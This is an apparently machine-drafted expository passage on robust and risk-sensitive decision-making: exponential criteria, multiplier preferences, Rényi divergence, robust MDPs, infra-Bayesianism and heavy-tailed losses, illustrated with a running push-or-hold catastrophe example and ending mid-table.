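*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) traces the study of such properties in control to *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000). The 2000 paper proves a stochastic version of the small gain theorem, a standard tool for showing that a system tolerates disturbances. Its inequality bounds the average power of a system's output in terms of the power of its input. In the linear example, suppose an unmodelled disturbance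 with mean square W adds to the noise. The controller for θ = 0.1 then has an average cost of at most 2.12 + 5W, even if the disturbance reacts to the state. For θ = 0.2 the bound is 3.50 + 2.5W, which is lower only if W is above about 0.55.

In the running example, the bound is exact only under the feared model and can be loose otherwise. If the true hazard is 1 in 1,000, the bound at the indifference point guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.61 from a push, but the actual mean is 1.

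### Multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent turned the penalty on alternative models into a theory of choice. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a decision maker who doubts that a model is correctly specified and wants rules that work well for a range of models around it. "Multiplier preferences" penalize relative entropy, as in the variational formula. "Constraint preferences" limit relative entropy and use the worst mean among the models within that limit.

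The constraint and multiplier agents can have the same worst-case model and still make different decisions. With a limit of 0.0098 nats per push, the constraint agent's worst-case hazard is 1 in 270, the same as the multiplier agent's. The constraint agent values a push at −1.71 and holds, while the multiplier agent adds back the relative-entropy penalty and is indifferent. The constraint agent is indifferent only when its limit is lowered to 0.0014 nats, where the worst-case hazard is 1 in 1,000.

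The parameter θ measures doubt about the model for a multiplier agent and dislike of variable returns in the exponential criterion. Each gamble has the same value under both interpretations, so we cannot tell which is right from choices made with a given reference model. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes 2009 work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent on the same question in financial markets. They found that modest doubts about a model can explain prices and choices that otherwise seem to require very strong risk aversion.

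Why an agent is risk-averse matters when it could learn more about the hazard. An agent that holds because it doubts its estimate of the hazard should push once a reliable measurement confirms that estimate, but an agent that holds because it dislikes the gamble itself should keep holding.

### Choosing θ by detectability

Interpreting θ as doubt about the model suggests a way to choose it. Barillas and colleagues, and others before them, ask how often a statistical test on a given amount of data would confuse the feared model with the reference model. The feared model is worth guarding against if the test could easily confuse the two, but not if it would almost certainly tell them apart.

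For exponential tilting, the test is simple. After n independent pushes, the logarithm of the likelihood of the data under the feared model divided by its likelihood under the reference model is

θ × (n c − total reward),

where c is the certainty equivalent of one push. The feared model therefore fits better exactly when the average reward is below c. At the indifference point, where c = 1, this means more than one accident per 1,000 pushes.

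| Number of pushes | Reference model true, test picks feared model | Feared model true, test picks reference model | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 69% | 35% |
| 500 | 5% | 16% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A designer who has data on 500 pushes and chooses an average error of 10% therefore gets θ ≈ 0.0036. With 10,000 pushes and the same error, the feared hazard is only about 1 in 2,000 and θ ≈ 0.0016. A push is then worth 1.75, so the agent pushes.

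Hansen and Miao (2018) ask in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments* how to carry such a parameter from one environment to another. Keeping θ fixed works badly. If the loss in an accident doubles to 2,000, the agent at θ = 0.0036 fears a hazard of about 1 in 8, which 500 pushes would almost immediately show to be wrong. Keeping the detection error fixed instead roughly halves θ and leaves the feared hazard at 1 in 270. This removes the exponential criterion's dependence on the unit of reward.

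The method can ignore good evidence that a catastrophe is rare. Suppose the reference hazard is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000. With 500 pushes and a 10% error, the agent still guards against a hazard of about 1 in 310, because so little data cannot rule it out. That is reasonable if the one-in-a-billion figure was a guess. If it came from sound physical knowledge, the test leaves out the agent's best evidence. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns that even plentiful data often contain little information about what matters for a decision.

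### Ten thousand safe periods

Suppose an agent at the indifference point has pushed 10,000 times without an accident. The chance of such a record is 37% under the reference model and about 7 in 10¹⁷ under the feared model, so the record favours the reference model by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵. Yet if θ and the reference model stay the same, the agent fears the same hazard of 1 in 270 on the next push as on the first, because nature can choose a new distortion at every date and past data do not increase the penalty for it.

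This would be sensible if the hazard could change without warning, for example because equipment wears out or an adversary adapts. A safe past is then weak evidence about the next period. Lanzani (2022) points out in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* that work on robust control often allows the departure from the model to vary over time. But if the hazard is constant, the agent is guarding against a model that its experience has practically ruled out.

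### Letting the concern change with evidence

Lanzani's agent becomes less concerned when its models explain the past well. It has a set of "structured" models, simplified descriptions of the world such as a central bank's competing theories of inflation, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each structured model it calculates the worst mean with a relative-entropy charge, then averages the results. The parameter that plays the role of θ is

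θ_t = (1/b_t) × ln[best likelihood under any model/best likelihood under a structured model],

where both likelihoods refer to the data so far and b_t grows without limit. With continuous outcomes, "any model" has to exclude some models, because otherwise one could fit the data perfectly.

If b_t = t and the only structured model has a hazard of 1 in 10,000, then after 10,000 safe pushes the best-fitting model has a hazard of zero. It fits the data only 2.7 times as well as the structured model, so θ_t is 0.0001 and the agent is almost risk-neutral. But a single accident in the first 100 pushes raises θ_t to 0.036, ten times the level at which the agent starts to hold.

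The growth of b_t determines what happens in the long run if every structured model is wrong. If b_t grows too fast, the concern disappears, and the agent ends up maximising expected utility under the best-fitting structured models. If it grows too slowly, the agent becomes as cautious as possible and plans for the worst model that the true one does not rule out. At intermediate rates, the ratio stays informative, and if the agent's behaviour settles, the concern settles at a level that reflects how badly the models fit. In a later version of the paper, Lanzani shows that only these intermediate rates meet two requirements. The agent must secure its minmax payoff even when its models are wrong, and when one of them is right, it must lose nothing beyond what agents usually lose by never trying some actions.

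Behaviour may also cycle. After the early accident, the agent in the example holds. Holding produces no surprises, so the logarithm stays the same while b_t keeps growing. θ_t falls below 0.0036 around period 1,000, and the agent pushes again. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain swings between conservative and aggressive monetary policy. Unlike a central bank, an agent facing a terminal catastrophe can't return to caution after a failure. Lanzani's setting doesn't cover this case, because it repeats the same decision problem for ever.

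Another approach keeps θ as a fixed taste for risk and uses data to shrink a set of possible models. Bielecki, Chen and Cialenco (2021), in *Risk-sensitive Markov decision problems under model uncertainty*, recalculate a confidence region for the unknown parameter in each period and plan for the worst value inside it. After 10,000 safe pushes, for example, a 95% upper limit on the hazard is about 3 in 10,000, and even at that hazard a push earns 1.7 on average. The state includes the current estimate, so the controller anticipates how the region will change. Bielecki and colleagues prove that their Bellman equation gives an optimal policy for finite horizons and leave the infinite horizon to later work.

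### Events that the reference model rules out

No choice of θ can account for an unforeseen disaster to which the reference model gives zero probability, because any model that makes it possible has infinite relative entropy. Nature can raise a hazard of 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 at a finite entropy penalty, but it cannot raise a hazard of zero. In the long-run game, nature likewise cannot use a transition that is impossible under every action.

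In the running example, holding is safe under the reference model, so it is worth 1 at every θ. If the designer has overlooked a fault that causes an accident in one holding period out of 100, even an extremely risk-averse agent will still hold. As θ grows, the criterion approaches the worst outcome that has positive probability under the reference model, which may be far better than the worst outcome that can actually happen. The exponential criterion protects against wrong probabilities for the dangers the designer included in the model, but not against dangers the designer left out.

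The same problem arises when the reference model comes from data. A sample of 1,000 pushes will probably contain no accident. If it contains none, an agent that uses the observed frequencies as its model values a push at exactly 2 for every θ.

The designer could respond by giving every conceivable disaster a tiny probability, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on probabilities and losses that the designer made up. Suppose the designer adds a 1 in a billion chance that holding causes a loss. At θ = 0.0036, a loss of 1,000 lowers the value of holding by only about 0.00001, but a loss of 10,000 lowers it to below −4,000. Some heavy-tailed losses make the criterion infinitely bad at any positive probability. An explicit uncertainty set can include models with new kinds of accident, but someone still has to think of those accidents.

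### Rényi divergence

Relative entropy is also a poor guide to how much a rare event's probability might be wrong. Atar and colleagues use Rényi divergence instead. For an order α other than 1, it is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

and it approaches relative entropy as α tends to 1. Higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under Q than under P. For any event F and any α above 1, their inequalities imply

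Q(F) ≤ [P(F) exp(D_α(Q‖P))]^((α−1)/α).

Let F be the event that 10,000 pushes include eleven or more accidents, in which case pushing earns less than holding. The probability of F is about 1 in 100 million at the reference hazard, and about 8 in a million if the true hazard is twice as high. The relative entropy between these two models over 10,000 pushes is 0.39 nats, which implies only that the true probability of F is below 2.8%. The Rényi bound with α = 3.6 is 14 in a million, less than twice the true probability.

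Their variational formula can also divide θ between dislike of risk and doubt about the model. If θ₁ is the part due to dislike of risk,

c_θ[R] = min over Q of { c_θ₁[R] under Q + (1/θ) D_α(Q‖P) }, with α = θ/(θ − θ₁).

The worst model tilts the reference probabilities only by the remainder, θ − θ₁. If dislike of risk accounts for half of θ at the indifference point, the hazard under the worst model is about 1 in 1,640 instead of 1 in 270. When α is above 1, Rényi divergence is also infinite for models that allow events the reference model rules out, so unforeseen disasters are still left out.

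Rényi divergence can also replace the control problem itself. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, start from the paths that a system would follow without control. They reweight each path by exp(−C/ℓ), where C is its total cost apart from the cost of control and ℓ is a positive constant. This gives a target distribution in which expensive paths are rare. Choosing the control that brings the system's actual paths as close as possible to the target, in Rényi divergence of order α, is then the same as risk-sensitive control with

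θ = (α − 1)/ℓ.

Orders above 1 give risk-averse control and orders below 1 give risk-seeking control, as earlier work had shown in discrete time. The divergence here measures distance from a desirable target, whereas relative entropy in the variational formula penalizes the models that the controller guards against.

The result covers finite horizons and requires control and noise to act on the system through the same channels. It also fixes the penalty on control. In one dimension, suppose control enters with strength g, noise enters with strength h, and the control penalty is ½ρu² per unit of time. The conditions of the theorem then give θ = (1 − 1/α) g²/(ρh²), so θ is below g²/(ρh²) for every order α. At that bound, nature and the controller would incur equal penalties for equal pushes on the system.

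Kataoka and colleagues propose the equivalence as a basis for control methods that simulate many random paths and weight them by cost. These methods would handle rare accidents poorly, because most batches of simulated paths would contain none.

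## Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP restricts alternative models to a set instead of penalizing them. For each state x and action a, the designer specifies an uncertainty set U(x, a) of probability distributions over the next state, and nature may pick any distribution in the set without penalty. Satia and Lave proposed the idea in 1973. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out the standard theory for discounted rewards.

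### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(y) be the best discounted return that the agent can guarantee from state y. Once the agent has chosen a in state x, nature can do harm in this period only through the distribution of the next state. If this choice leaves nature's later choices free, the worst distribution is the one with the lowest expected value of today's reward plus the discounted guarantee. The agent picks the action for which this minimum is highest:

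V(x) = max over a of { min over q in U(x, a) of Σ q(y) [r(x, a, y) + βV(y)] }.

As with the nested criterion, each round of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of β, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille prove in *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) that, with discounting, a nature that reacts to the whole history can do no more harm than one that fixes a single model for ever.

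In the running example, suppose the hazard of pushing lies somewhere between zero and h. In the recoverable version, the worst mean reward of a push is 2 − 1,000h. If h is 1 in 1,000, this equals 1, so pushing and holding guarantee the same mean reward. The reference hazard of 1 in 10,000 doesn't affect this result, because only the upper end of the interval matters. In the terminal version, with the same interval, always pushing is worth 1/(1 − 0.999β) in the worst case, which is less than the value of holding at every discount factor. At β = 0.99 it is worth 91, compared with 100 for holding and 188 for pushing at the reference hazard.

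### Rectangularity

The derivation assumed that nature chooses independently for each state and action. A set with a separate U(x, a) for each state and action is "sa-rectangular". An "s-rectangular" set allows links between actions in the same state, but not between states. Nature then chooses the transition probabilities for all the actions in a state before the agent's action is drawn, so the agent may do better by randomising. With discounting, a Bellman equation still holds if the sets are convex and closed, but the maximum is over probability distributions on actions.

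In practice, uncertainty is often linked across states. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of a confidence region estimated from data, in which a large error in one transition probability limits how large the errors in the others can be. In medicine, a patient's genetic background can affect many transitions at once.

A small example shows why such links make planning hard. Suppose the agent in the recoverable version works at two sites in turn. Exactly one site has a faulty valve, and pushing there has a hazard of 1 in 800. Pushing at the other site is safe. Nature chooses which site has the fault.

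| Policy | Worst average reward if exactly one site is faulty | Worst average reward if nature chooses separately for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at both sites | 1 | 1 |
| Push at one site only | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Push at both sites | 1.375 | 0.75 |

Pushing at both sites is the best policy, but an agent that starts by holding and considers one site at a time never finds it. The worst model for one site depends on what the agent does at the other, so no equation can give each site its own value. A rectangular set makes such an equation possible by adding a model in which both valves are faulty, and the agent then holds at both sites.

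### Can the set contain a catastrophe missing from the reference model?

Most uncertainty sets are balls, containing every distribution within some distance of the reference model. The choice of distance determines whether an accident with zero probability under the reference model can have positive probability under another distribution in the ball.

| Type of set | Highest hazard allowed if the reference hazard is zero |
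|---|---|
| Interval for each probability | The upper limit the designer writes down |
| Total variation, radius ρ | ρ |
| Relative entropy from the reference model, any finite radius | 0 |
| Relative entropy with the two models swapped, radius η | 1 − exp(−η) |
| Wasserstein distance, radius ε | ε/d, where d is the distance from the normal outcome to the accident |

The total variation between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The worst model puts the moved probability on the worst outcome on the list, however implausible that outcome is. Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount moved by how far it moves, so it suits quantities such as water levels, where a flood slightly higher than any on record is more plausible than one ten metres higher.

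A relative-entropy ball excludes models that allow an accident the reference model rules out, but it can include models that remove a possible recovery. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, a preprint, note that all models in the ball keep every transition of the reference model only if the radius is small enough. Removing a transition of probability p requires a radius of at least −ln(1 − p) nats. In the earlier example, a crisis has a 10% chance of ending each period, so a ball with a radius of about 0.105 nats contains a model in which the crisis never ends.

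Bäuerle and Glauner cite the theorem that every coherent risk measure, under a mild continuity condition, is the worst mean over a set of models. Like the models in a relative-entropy set, these give zero probability to whatever the reference model rules out. Interval, total-variation and Wasserstein sets can include models that give such outcomes positive probability, but only if the designer has included the outcomes as states.

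A set that can contain new accidents doesn't always make the agent more careful. Suppose the designer uses a total-variation ball of the same radius ρ for every action. In the recoverable version, this lowers the worst mean of both actions by 1,000ρ, so pushing stays 0.9 ahead at any radius. The set affects the choice only if the radii differ, for instance because the designer has much better evidence about holding than about pushing.

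### When every action might be fatal

The same ball causes more trouble in the terminal version. If holding carries any risk of a fatal accident in some model in the ball, even 1 in a billion per period, that hazard can apply in every period. Every policy then ends in an accident with certainty, so all policies have a worst-case long-run average of zero and can't be ranked by it. The guaranteed average from holding drops from 1 to zero even if holding is perfectly safe in the reference model and the ball is arbitrarily small.

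The agent can still compare worst-case totals up to the accident. With reference hazards of zero for holding and p for pushing, and the same radius ρ for both, these are

1/ρ − 1,000 for always holding and 2/(ρ + p) − 1,000 for always pushing.

The agent holds if the radius ρ is below p and pushes if ρ is above p. If p is 1 in 10,000, a designer who becomes more doubtful and raises ρ from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 makes the agent bolder, switching it from holding to pushing. When nature can end the process soon whatever the agent does, the agent has little future income to protect. This is similar to Chen's decline settings, where the agent gambles near ruin.

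### Average optimality

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for closed sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic stationary policy has the best worst-case average reward. If each set is a polytope, with flat sides and finitely many corners, nature needs only the corners. The problem is then a game with finitely many possible moves, to which a theorem from 1969 applies. For a set with curved sides, the proof picks a nearly worst model for each of the finitely many deterministic stationary policies and replaces the set with the polytope that these models span. As with discounting, nature gains nothing by remembering the past.

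A worst model need not exist, however. In one of their examples, the process leaves its starting state with probability a in each period, where a varies between models. On leaving, it moves permanently either to a state that pays −1 per period, with probability at most 1 − a, or to one that pays zero. The long-run average can be as low as −0.99 when a = 0.01, and −0.999 when a = 0.001. But at a = 0 the process never leaves and the average is zero, so the infimum is −1 and no model attains it. Taking the limit of the worst discounted models would therefore produce the harmless model with a = 0.

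With s-rectangular sets, the agent may need memory. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt the Big Match, a game from 1968. Nature fixes a probability p in advance, and in every period the agent either continues or stops. Continuing gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Stopping moves the agent permanently to one of two states. With probability 1 − p, it is a state that gives a reward of 1 in every period, and otherwise it is one that gives 0.

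- An agent that always continues gets an average of zero if p = 0.
- An agent that stops with any fixed positive probability in each period is certain to stop eventually, and gets zero if p = 1.
- An agent that tosses a fair coin once, in the first period, and then either stops or continues for ever gets ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is.

No policy can guarantee an average above ½, because every policy averages ½ when p = ½. The best stationary policy guarantees an average of zero, while a policy that uses the date can guarantee ½. Discounting hides the problem. At β = 0.99, the best policy stops with probability 0.01 in each period and guarantees a discounted return of about 49.7, or 0.497 when spread evenly over time. Yet its guaranteed long-run average is zero, as is that of the best policy at every other discount factor.

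In another s-rectangular example, policies can guarantee an average arbitrarily close to 1, but none can guarantee 1. The guarantee improves slightly as the agent takes a risky action with smaller and smaller probability, but it drops to 0 if the agent never takes that action.

### Blackwell optimality

Unlike ordinary finite MDPs, robust MDPs can lack a policy that is best for every β close enough to 1, even with sa-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct two actions whose uncertainty sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often. As β approaches 1, the worst model in each set moves along the set's boundary, and the better action changes infinitely many times.

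This failure matters little in practice. Some deterministic stationary policy comes within any chosen margin of the best discounted return per period for all β close enough to 1. The policies with this property are exactly those that are optimal for the worst-case average. The endless crossing also requires sets with an artificial boundary, and it can't happen if the sets are "definable", which roughly means that one can describe them with polynomials and exponentials. Intervals and balls in total variation, relative entropy or Wasserstein distance are all definable, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists for each of them.

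For s-rectangular sets, even a simple polytope can rule out a single policy that stays optimal as the discount factor β approaches 1. In the paper's example, the agent chooses once between two actions and nature fixes a probability p. With probability p, the first action earns 1 in every period forever, while the second earns 1 immediately and nothing later. Otherwise, the first action earns nothing, while the second earns nothing immediately but 1 in every later period. To protect itself against the worst p, the agent chooses the first action with probability 1 − 1/(2β). This is 0.4949 at β = 0.99 and 0.4995 at β = 0.999, so the optimal policy keeps changing with β.

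### Computing the worst-case average

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods for sa-rectangular sets. One applies the discounted robust Bellman update repeatedly while the discount factor rises towards 1. The other uses a robust form of relative value iteration to solve an equation for the average directly. Both assume that every policy produces a unichain, a process with a single recurrent class, under every model in the set, so that the average doesn't depend on where the process starts.

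Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study the same kind of equation for s-rectangular sets, with a single average α:

u(x) = max over the agent's choices of { min over nature's choices of E[r − α + u(y)] }.

Whenever the equation has a solution, α is the best average that the agent can guarantee against a nature with memory, and a stationary policy attains that average if the maximum exists. A solution exists under weaker conditions than the unichain assumption. If the sets are closed, it is enough that nature faces a "weakly communicating" MDP for every stationary policy of the agent. In such an MDP, nature can steer between any two states, except for some that the process eventually leaves for good whatever nature does.

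Any theory with one average for all starting states is of no use for terminal catastrophes. From "ended" the average is zero, so it would have to be zero from "working" too. Wang and Atia allow the average g(x) to depend on the state and solve two linked equations for sa-rectangular sets. The gain equation is

g(x) = max over a of { min over q in U(x, a) of Σ q(y) g(y) }.

The bias equation keeps only the actions and distributions that attain these optima, and uses them to find a second function h:

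g(x) + h(x) = max over a of { min over q of Σ q(y) [r(x, a, y) + h(y)] }.

Both the agent and nature thus put the long-run average ahead of any finite reward. Suppose holding is safe in the terminal example and the hazard of pushing is at most 1 in 1,000. Then g is 1 while the agent is working, and the gain equation excludes pushing because it guarantees a gain of only 0.999. If holding might also be fatal, with a hazard of up to 1 in a billion, g is zero and the gain equation excludes nothing. The bias equation still ranks holding above pushing, because h is then the worst-case total reward up to the accident. That total is about a billion for always holding and 1,000 for always pushing. Wang and Atia's theorem doesn't guarantee this ranking, since it guarantees only an optimal average, which every policy has here.

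They prove that the two equations have a finite solution whenever the sets are polytopes. With relative-entropy balls, a solution may not exist if the radius is large enough to delete a transition. Their algorithm first estimates g by planning for N periods and dividing the result by N. It then repeats the Bellman update, subtracting this estimate and averaging each result with the starting point to keep the values stable. For polytopes, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/N. They tested the algorithm on three models with three to six states. It found optimal policies, while the non-robust version chose policies with worse guarantees.

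*Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2023) also uses polytopes, reducing the robust MDP to a game in which the agent and nature take turns. After each of the agent's actions, nature picks a corner of the polytope for that action. For an interval of hazards from zero to 1 in 1,000, the corners are the two endpoints. Each period of the robust MDP becomes two moves in the game, so the rewards are doubled to keep the average the same. Their policy iteration for this game needs no unichain assumption, and in their experiments it was much more efficient than the value iteration of Wang, Velasquez and colleagues. The size of the game grows linearly with the total number of corners, which can be huge. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that in more than sixty years nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for games of this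 type.

### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

Robust MDPs with sa-rectangular sets are overly cautious for two reasons. They plan for the worst probabilities for every state and action at once, as with the two faulty valves, and the set stays the same even after 10,000 safe pushes. A common complaint is that the model can change to a harmful one in every period, but with these sets a fixed model can do essentially as much harm.

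One remedy is to set a budget for nature's departures from the reference model. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed sets in which only a limited number of states can depart from it. A budget can also limit the number of periods. Suppose holding is normally safe in the terminal version, but nature can raise its hazard to 1 in 1,000 in at most ten periods. Always holding then guarantees an average of 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, whereas without the limit nature could reduce it to zero. In the recoverable version, a finite budget does not affect the long-run average, so the agent pushes. Such a budget suits passing disturbances such as storms, but it does not protect against a permanently faulty valve, which would exhaust the budget within ten periods.

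Another remedy is to keep the model fixed over time and let the agent learn which one it is. Wang and Si's 2026 paper does this without assuming that the set is rectangular. Each model has a best achievable average reward, and no policy can guarantee more than the lowest of these across the set. A learning agent attains this bound if its average loss from not knowing the model tends to zero uniformly over the set. Such agents exist if every model is weakly communicating.

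In the recoverable version, suppose pushing has a fixed hazard between zero and 1 in 100. A learner earns an average of 1 in the worst case and 1.9 if the hazard is 1 in 10,000. An agent that always holds earns 1 in both cases. The two agents are equal under the worst-case criterion, although the learner is never worse in the long run and is often better.

The learner may do badly for a long time first without lowering its long-run average, so Wang and Si also measure the total shortfall below the guaranteed average. For a typical learner, this shortfall grows without limit, for instance as the square root of time. Their design keeps it bounded by following the best policy for the worst model while testing whether the observations fit that model, and it starts to learn only if they don't. In the example, the best policy for the worst model is to hold. Holding produces no evidence about pushing,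 so this agent never discovers that the hazard is low.

Terminal catastrophes violate the condition on the models, and the formula then gives a value higher than the agent can guarantee. Suppose that in the terminal version exactly one action carries a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the other carries none, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An informed agent would earn an average of 1 if pushing is the dangerous action and 2 if holding is. The formula gives the lower of these, 1. But a run survives only if the agent takes the dangerous action finitely often, and the agent gets no warning before the accident. Its best policy is to choose at random at the start, holding for ever with probability 2/3 and pushing for ever with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average of 2/3. If the danger could instead switch at random between the two actions in every period, all policies would get zero.

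### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to choose for the worst case in a set of whole environments. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a complete description of an environment, giving the probability of every observation after every history. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of these descriptions, so it can cap the hazard of pushing at 1 in 1,000 and leave everything else open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest minimum expected utility over the set. The motivation is that the real world is too complicated for any of the agent's complete descriptions to be exactly right, but a partial description can still be true.

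The difficulty is in updating. Suppose a lamp shows green or red with equal probability. After red, the agent receives a fixed income and has no choice to make. After green, it can either hold, which earns 1, or push. The agent considers two models possible.

| | Income after red | Mean reward of pushing after green |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 |

Before the lamp lights up, a plan to push after green has an expected value of 2 under model A and 1 under model B, so its worst-case value is 1. A plan to hold has a worst-case value of only 0.5, because the reward after red is zero under model B. The agent therefore plans to push. If it sees green and then takes the worst case over both models, pushing is worth 0 and holding is worth 1, so it abandons the plan.

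Kosoy and Appel's rule tracks two more numbers for each model: the probability it assigned to what has happened, and the expected utility under the model from the branches that did not happen. After green, each model has a weight of 0.5, and model A also has a constant of 2 from the red branch. Pushing is worth 0 + 2 under A and 1 + 0 under B, while holding is worth 2.5 under A and 0.5 under B. Pushing again has the higher minimum, 1 compared with 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. Rescaling all the values by the same factor afterwards doesn't change the choice.

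These extra numbers would be unnecessary with a rectangular set, because nature could combine the zero income after red with the zero reward for pushing, and the agent would plan to hold from the start. The infra-Bayesian rule gives consistent plans even with coupled sets, but the agent has to remember what might have happened. Unlike Bayes' rule, the update also depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done on the other branches.

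Taking a minimum over environments doesn't prevent the collapse under unavoidable hazard. If the set contains an environment in which every policy leads to the worst possible outcome, all policies have the same minimum. But an infra-Bayesian agent can also hold several hypotheses, each of them a set of environments, and average their minimums using prior probabilities. Suppose it gives 1% to the hypothesis that every action is eventually fatal, and 99% to the hypothesis that holding is safe and pushing has a hazard of at most 1 in 1,000. In the terminal version, always holding then has an average minimum of 0.99, and always pushing has zero. The fatal hypothesis adds zero to every policy's average, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

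## Heavy tails and probabilities too small to measure

So far, every accident in the running example has cost exactly 1,000. Losses from real floods, market crashes and industrial accidents vary enormously, and the worst on record may be far smaller than the worst possible. Suppose instead that the loss L in an accident follows a Pareto distribution with

P(L > x) = (2,000/(2,000 + x))³.

The mean loss is still 1,000, so a push still earns 1.9 on average. But the loss now exceeds 10,000 in about 1 accident in 216, and 100,000 in about 1 in 133,000.

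### Infinitely bad at every θ

The exponential criterion depends on E[exp(θL)]. If doubling x makes a loss above x at most eight times rarer, this expectation is infinite for every θ above zero, because doubling x also squares exp(θx), which eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. The same is true of every heavy-tailed loss, meaning one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. A lognormal loss, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is a milder case because all its moments are finite, but E[exp(θL)] is still infinite for every θ above zero.

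The mean-minus-variance rule misses this breakdown. With the Pareto loss, it values a push at 1.9 − 200θ, or 1.7 at θ = 0.001, but the exact value is minus infinity. The breakdown point is zero here, whereas in finite models it was positive and a designer could keep θ below it. A policy that pushes only once is therefore as bad as one that always pushes. If holding also carries a chance of such an accident, even 1 in a trillion, all policies tie at minus infinity.

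With a heavy tail, EVaR is also minus infinity, because it is the best value over all positive θ and each of those values is minus infinity. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) recommends EVaR as a conservative certificate for limits on CVaR, but no policy exposed to a heavy-tailed loss can obtain that certificate.

The worst case over models explains the result. Let t be the probability, under the reference model, that a push causes a loss above M. Suppose we mix in, with weight w, a model in which such a loss is certain. The relative entropy of the mixture is at most w ln(1/t), while the mean loss rises by roughly wM or more. For the Pareto loss, ln(1/t) grows only as fast as the logarithm of M. A relative-entropy limit of 0.001 nats therefore allows models that lower the mean reward of a push by at least 35 using losses above 1 million, and by at least 20,000 using losses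 above 1 billion, and the reduction grows without bound as M increases. If the tail fell exponentially, ln(1/t) would grow in proportion to M, and a small relative-entropy limit would allow only a limited increase in mean loss.

CVaR is finite as long as the mean is. At α = 1% the CVaR of a push is still −8, because the mean loss is unchanged. At α = 1 in a million, the tail contains only the worst 1% of accidents, and the CVaR is about −11,900 instead of −998. If the exponent 3 in the Pareto formula were 1 or less, the mean loss would be infinite, and neither CVaR nor expected return could rank the exposed policies.

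### Capping the loss

A cap on the loss makes the exponential criterion finite again. In the table, any loss above the cap counts as equal to it.

| Largest possible loss | Value of a push at θ = 0.001 | θ at which the agent stops pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −12 | 0.00065 |
| 100,000 | −79,000 | 0.00011 |
| 1 million | −972,000 | 0.000017 |
| 1 billion | about −1 billion | 0.00000003 |

The mean reward of a push is 1.90 in every row. Raising the cap from 100,000 to 1 billion changes the mean by only 0.00004, but makes the agent stop pushing at a θ about 3,700 times lower. Once θ times the cap is large, the value of a push is close to minus the cap, and the probabilities hardly matter. A decision based on a guessed cap is therefore also a guess. Some caps have a sound basis, such as a company's total assets, although other people may bear any loss beyond those.

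### The dismal theorem

Economists know this difficulty from Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem", which came out of his work on climate change. He used a standard utility function under which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is a positive constant. Since C^(−η) = exp(−η ln C), the expected value of a sure extra unit has the same form as the exponential criterion, with ln C as the return.

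Weitzman assumed that society must infer the spread of ln C from limited data. Even if ln C is normal for any given spread, averaging over the possible spreads produces a heavy-tailed Student t distribution. The expected value of the extra unit is then infinite, so society should give up any amount of consumption today to secure it. To keep this value finite, he set a lower limit on consumption, and proved that the value grows without bound as the limit approaches zero.

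The expectation can be infinite because of very remote events. Suppose 51 years of data give a standard deviation of 2% for annual growth, and η is 2. The expectation then diverges only because of years in which consumption falls by a factor of more than about 100 billion. Under the same beliefs, such a year has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁴.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued that if this value has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that only the first guaranteed unit has infinite value. Once society has secured some minimum, consumption can't fall to zero, so further units have finite value and the total worth paying is finite.

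These replies refute the conclusion that society should pay without limit, but they are weaker against Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer depends heavily on a limit nobody knows how to set. The table of caps shows the same dependence for the exponential criterion.

### Evidence from accident-free trials

A bounded loss still leaves the hazard to estimate. If n trials have produced no accident, the usual 95% upper bound on the hazard is the value of p at which such a record would have a probability of only 5%:

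(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The next table assumes a fixed loss of 1,000. It shows the highest hazard at which the agent in the recoverable version would push, and how many safe pushes it takes to bring the upper bound on the hazard down to that level.

| θ | Highest acceptable hazard | Safe pushes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
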